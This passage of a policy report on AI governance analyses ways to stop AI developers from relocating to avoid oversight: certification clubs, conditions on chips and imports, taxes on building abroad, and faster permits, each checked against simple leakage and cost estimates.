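A club gives countries a reason to join by reserving some benefit for members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of individual companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt and enforce oversight rules that met a minimum standard. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries or to import goods and services that depended on AI from those countries.

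One model for such a club is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about 40 members, but over 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Teams of experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well it enforces them. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses and a shorter blacklist of high-risk ones. It cannot fine anyone, but banks elsewhere become more careful about dealing with a listed country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

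The FATF has changed countries' laws more than their practice. In 2022, it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still struggled to act effectively against money laundering. An AI club could have the same problem if a country passed a testing law but hired nobody to enforce it.

Access to chips could be a stronger incentive than access to banks, at least for now. It also affects a different part of the leakage formula, because a country that can't buy new chips can't expand quickly. If a chip condition cut u from 4 to 1, leakage at 75% coverage would fall from 50% to 20%, a larger drop than from raising coverage to 90%. The effect would also come quickly. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a country that starts with 5% of it and receives no new chips will have 2% after one year and 0.8% after two.

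The United States already has much of the necessary legal framework. Its November 2026 rule makes chip licences depend on which customers a data centre serves, and could in principle make them depend on safety testing too. However, BIS said the rule was meant to protect national security and promote the adoption of American technology worldwide. American companies would lose the market in every country that a club excluded, so the United States might be reluctant to enforce strict conditions.

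### Would a club create its own rivals?

Sceptics argue that countries shut out of a club will build their own supply chains, making the club's threats ineffective. The US chip controls provide some evidence for this. Chinese manufacturers gained a large share of their home market, and Beijing discouraged imports even after the United States relaxed its rules.

Unlike the controls, a club offers a cheap way to comply. Suppose a country's developers spend $10 billion a year on compute. Oversight that adds 3% would cost them $300 million a year. If doing without the club's chips made their computing 50% more expensive, that would cost them $5 billion a year, so joining would be far cheaper than building a rival industry.

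But this assumes that members can rely on the offer. If the country's government thought there was a 10% chance each year that the United States would cut off its chip supply for an unrelated reason, the expected loss would be $500 million a year, more than the cost of oversight. The government might then join the club but still subsidise its own chips.

Recent events make that fear reasonable. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) describes how American restrictions in June 2026 temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and disrupted businesses and governments across Europe. Austria then reportedly urged the EU to try to attract Anthropic. Toma, a business adviser, doubts that moving would free the company from American pressure, because it would still need American chips and cloud services, and a government has to control only one critical part of the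 supply chain. This is a good argument that a club would have leverage, and it is also why Toma wants Europe to build its own infrastructure.

A club would probably have the most influence over countries in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Latin America, which want advanced chips and can't make them. Developers might otherwise go to these countries to avoid a rule. The club would have much less influence over China. Its leverage would shrink as alternatives improved, so members would do better to set up inspections early.

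### Conditions on imported AI services

A country can also require foreign AI services to meet the same standard as domestic ones. The EU takes this approach to carbon emissions. Its border charge, which began to apply to imports in January 2026, makes importers of steel, cement and a few other goods pay for the carbon emitted in making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A factory that leaves the EU to escape the carbon price therefore doesn't avoid that cost on goods it sells back to the EU.

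The EU's AI Act already covers foreign models sold in Europe. A border condition could also cover how developers train them. For example, a government could allow a model onto its market only if the developer trained it in a country with adequate oversight, or at a site that inspectors could visit. Control over access to its customers would then give the government some influence over training abroad. This would suit the EU, which has less than 5% of the world's compute but many valuable customers. A large developer that stood to lose $2.4 billion a year by leaving the EU, as in the earlier example, would accept an expensive inspection rather than leave.

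Carbon rules can protect exporters by refunding what they paid, but exempting exporters from a safety test would make the test pointless. A developer that sells mostly to countries without the rule would therefore still have a reason to leave. A border condition also misses the same things as other rules on sales, such as internal use and open-weight models.

Trager and colleagues suggested covering goods made with AI, which would be much harder than covering AI services. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. Other governments may also see the condition as disguised protectionism and retaliate, particularly if domestic developers find it easier to get approval. Accepting tests done abroad to the same standard would weaken that complaint.

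### Taxing companies that build abroad

On 20 November 2026, President Donald Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. According to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026), he didn't explain how the government would enforce the tax and hadn't yet told officials about the plan.

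It was unclear whether companies that paid the threatened tax could build data centres abroad. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "If they do that, they can", but also reports him saying that the administration would not allow a proposed data centre in Finland because China would otherwise "take all of them".

Trump said at a briefing that he would tax US companies that build data centres abroad. By the next day, the White House had repeated the remarks in a summary of the briefing but had not published a policy (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* points out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority, whereas most other laws can need 60 votes in the Senate, so a tax may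 be easier to pass than an oversight rule.

The Finnish project was probably Google's. The company announced in September that it would invest €13 billion across four sites there. Trump responded that Google found American permits too difficult to get and should change its mind, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026). Google, Microsoft and TikTok together plan to invest over $30.2 billion in Finland (Hong, 2026, *Meet the data center capital of Europe*). But Finland has its own rules, and in October a regulator there told Google to stop work because it had cleared an estimated 250,000 trees before the environmental review was finished (Hong, 2026, *Google told to halt work on Finnish data centers*).

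A penalty adds to the cost of relocation:

regulatory cost avoided > relocation cost + profit lost by moving + penalty

Over five years, the developer in the earlier example would save $15 million by moving, but the move would cost $13 million. Any penalty above $2 million, or 0.4% of what it would spend on computing in that time, would keep it at home. So a tax meant only to stop firms from escaping a 3% compliance cost wouldn't need to be large.

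A heavy tax would mostly affect companies that build abroad for reasons other than avoiding regulation, such as cheap power, faster permits or nearby customers. At a 20% rate, Google would owe €2.6 billion on its Finnish plan, so it would go ahead only if those sites were worth at least that much more to it than the best alternative. It might instead build in the United States, where it would compete for scarce electricity, or rent a data centre built by a foreign company, unless the tax covered leases. The United States had a similar problem with companies that moved their legal home abroad to pay less tax. A 2004 law treats such a company as American if its former shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent, because otherwise the company could lower its taxes just by changing its paperwork.

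Defining what to tax would also be difficult. Cloud companies' foreign sites often run ordinary workloads alongside AI, and some are older than large language models (Deutscher, 2026, *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad*). Amazon's cloud business plans to invest €18 billion in Germany next year, only part of it in data centres.

A penalty could reduce leakage, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute, including much of the capacity abroad. If it cut the elasticity of supply elsewhere from 4 to 2, leakage at 75% coverage would fall from 50% to 33%. But Finland is in the EU, so computing that moves there goes to a place that has AI rules. A penalty designed to prevent avoidance would exempt countries with comparable oversight, while Trump's proposal seems intended to keep data centres and jobs in the United States.

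The proposal also conflicts with the chip rule that took effect the day before. As Morrison Foerster explains, the rule exempts qualifying American companies from its new licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia and Brazil if the seller reports the transaction. This makes it easier for American companies than for their foreign rivals to build there, but the proposal would tax them for doing so.

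Threatening a tax can affect investment even if the tax is never imposed, because a company choosing a site has to consider that it might apply for decades. The threat may delay foreign projects. It may also make foreign companies more cautious about moving to the United States if they think they would have to pay to leave.

### Paying firms to stay

Governments can also make it more attractive for firms to stay. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes an order for faster federal permits and financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives. Data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand can qualify. On 19 November 2026, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The bill now goes to the House.

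A faster permit could earn a developer far more than oversight would cost it. The 100-megawatt site in the electricity-tax example earned its developer $700 million a year in profit. Opening such a site three months earlier would be worth up to $175 million, enough to cover more than 17 years of compliance at $10 million a year. A government could offer the faster permit only to companies that accept testing and inspection, which would make compliance the quickest way to build.

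An obvious objection to paying firms to stay is that much of the money goes to firms that would have stayed anyway, as Martin and colleagues found with free carbon permits. Countries may also outbid one another until the companies collect most of the benefit. Faster permitting for data centres costs the government little money, but it can leave less time for environmental review and local objections, and American voters have just shown how strongly they feel about data centres. Companies are now promising to take fewer subsidies and offering more money to the communities that host them. Trump says that builders in Louisiana pay teachers $50,000 to get a project approved. Politicians would now find it hard to defend a new subsidy for data centres.

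### Prospects at the end of 2026

The United States and China have started talking but have not agreed on any common oversight of AI development. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The two governments had also announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September. The channel could help them respond to an accident, but it doesn't change what developers have to do, so it doesn't change the covered share.

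It is also hard for a country to lead a club of allies while telling companies not to build in the other members' territory. Trump said that the United States would join a new AI accelerator with Australia, India and Japan only "on a limited basis", because "We're keeping it in this country."

In the United States, six companies have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Other countries could accept these audits as a start on a common standard. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company could abandon them without moving any of its operations, and smaller developers never made them.

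Congress could replace them with law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement could delay releases longer than any of the laws discussed so far, which would give companies more reason to leave. But a binding American rule would also cover about three-quarters of the world's compute.

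The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, which gives other governments less to copy for now. But its rules for general-purpose models remain in force and are the closest thing to an international standard that developers already follow.

National plans to build more compute could help or hurt efforts to limit avoidance. A hospital or government agency that can use a domestic data centre has less need for a foreign one, and regulators can inspect large sites in their own country. Toma reports that American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market, so European regulators now depend partly on foreign firms to see what happens on their own territory.

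But new capacity in a country with weak rules gives developers another place to go. If countries outside an American rule increased their share of the world's compute from 25% to 35%, leakage in the example would rise from 50% to 58%. If those countries adopted comparable oversight before the new sites opened, the share of compute covered by the rules would grow instead. Since a large site takes about two years to build, governments have the most influence while companies are still waiting for permits and chips.
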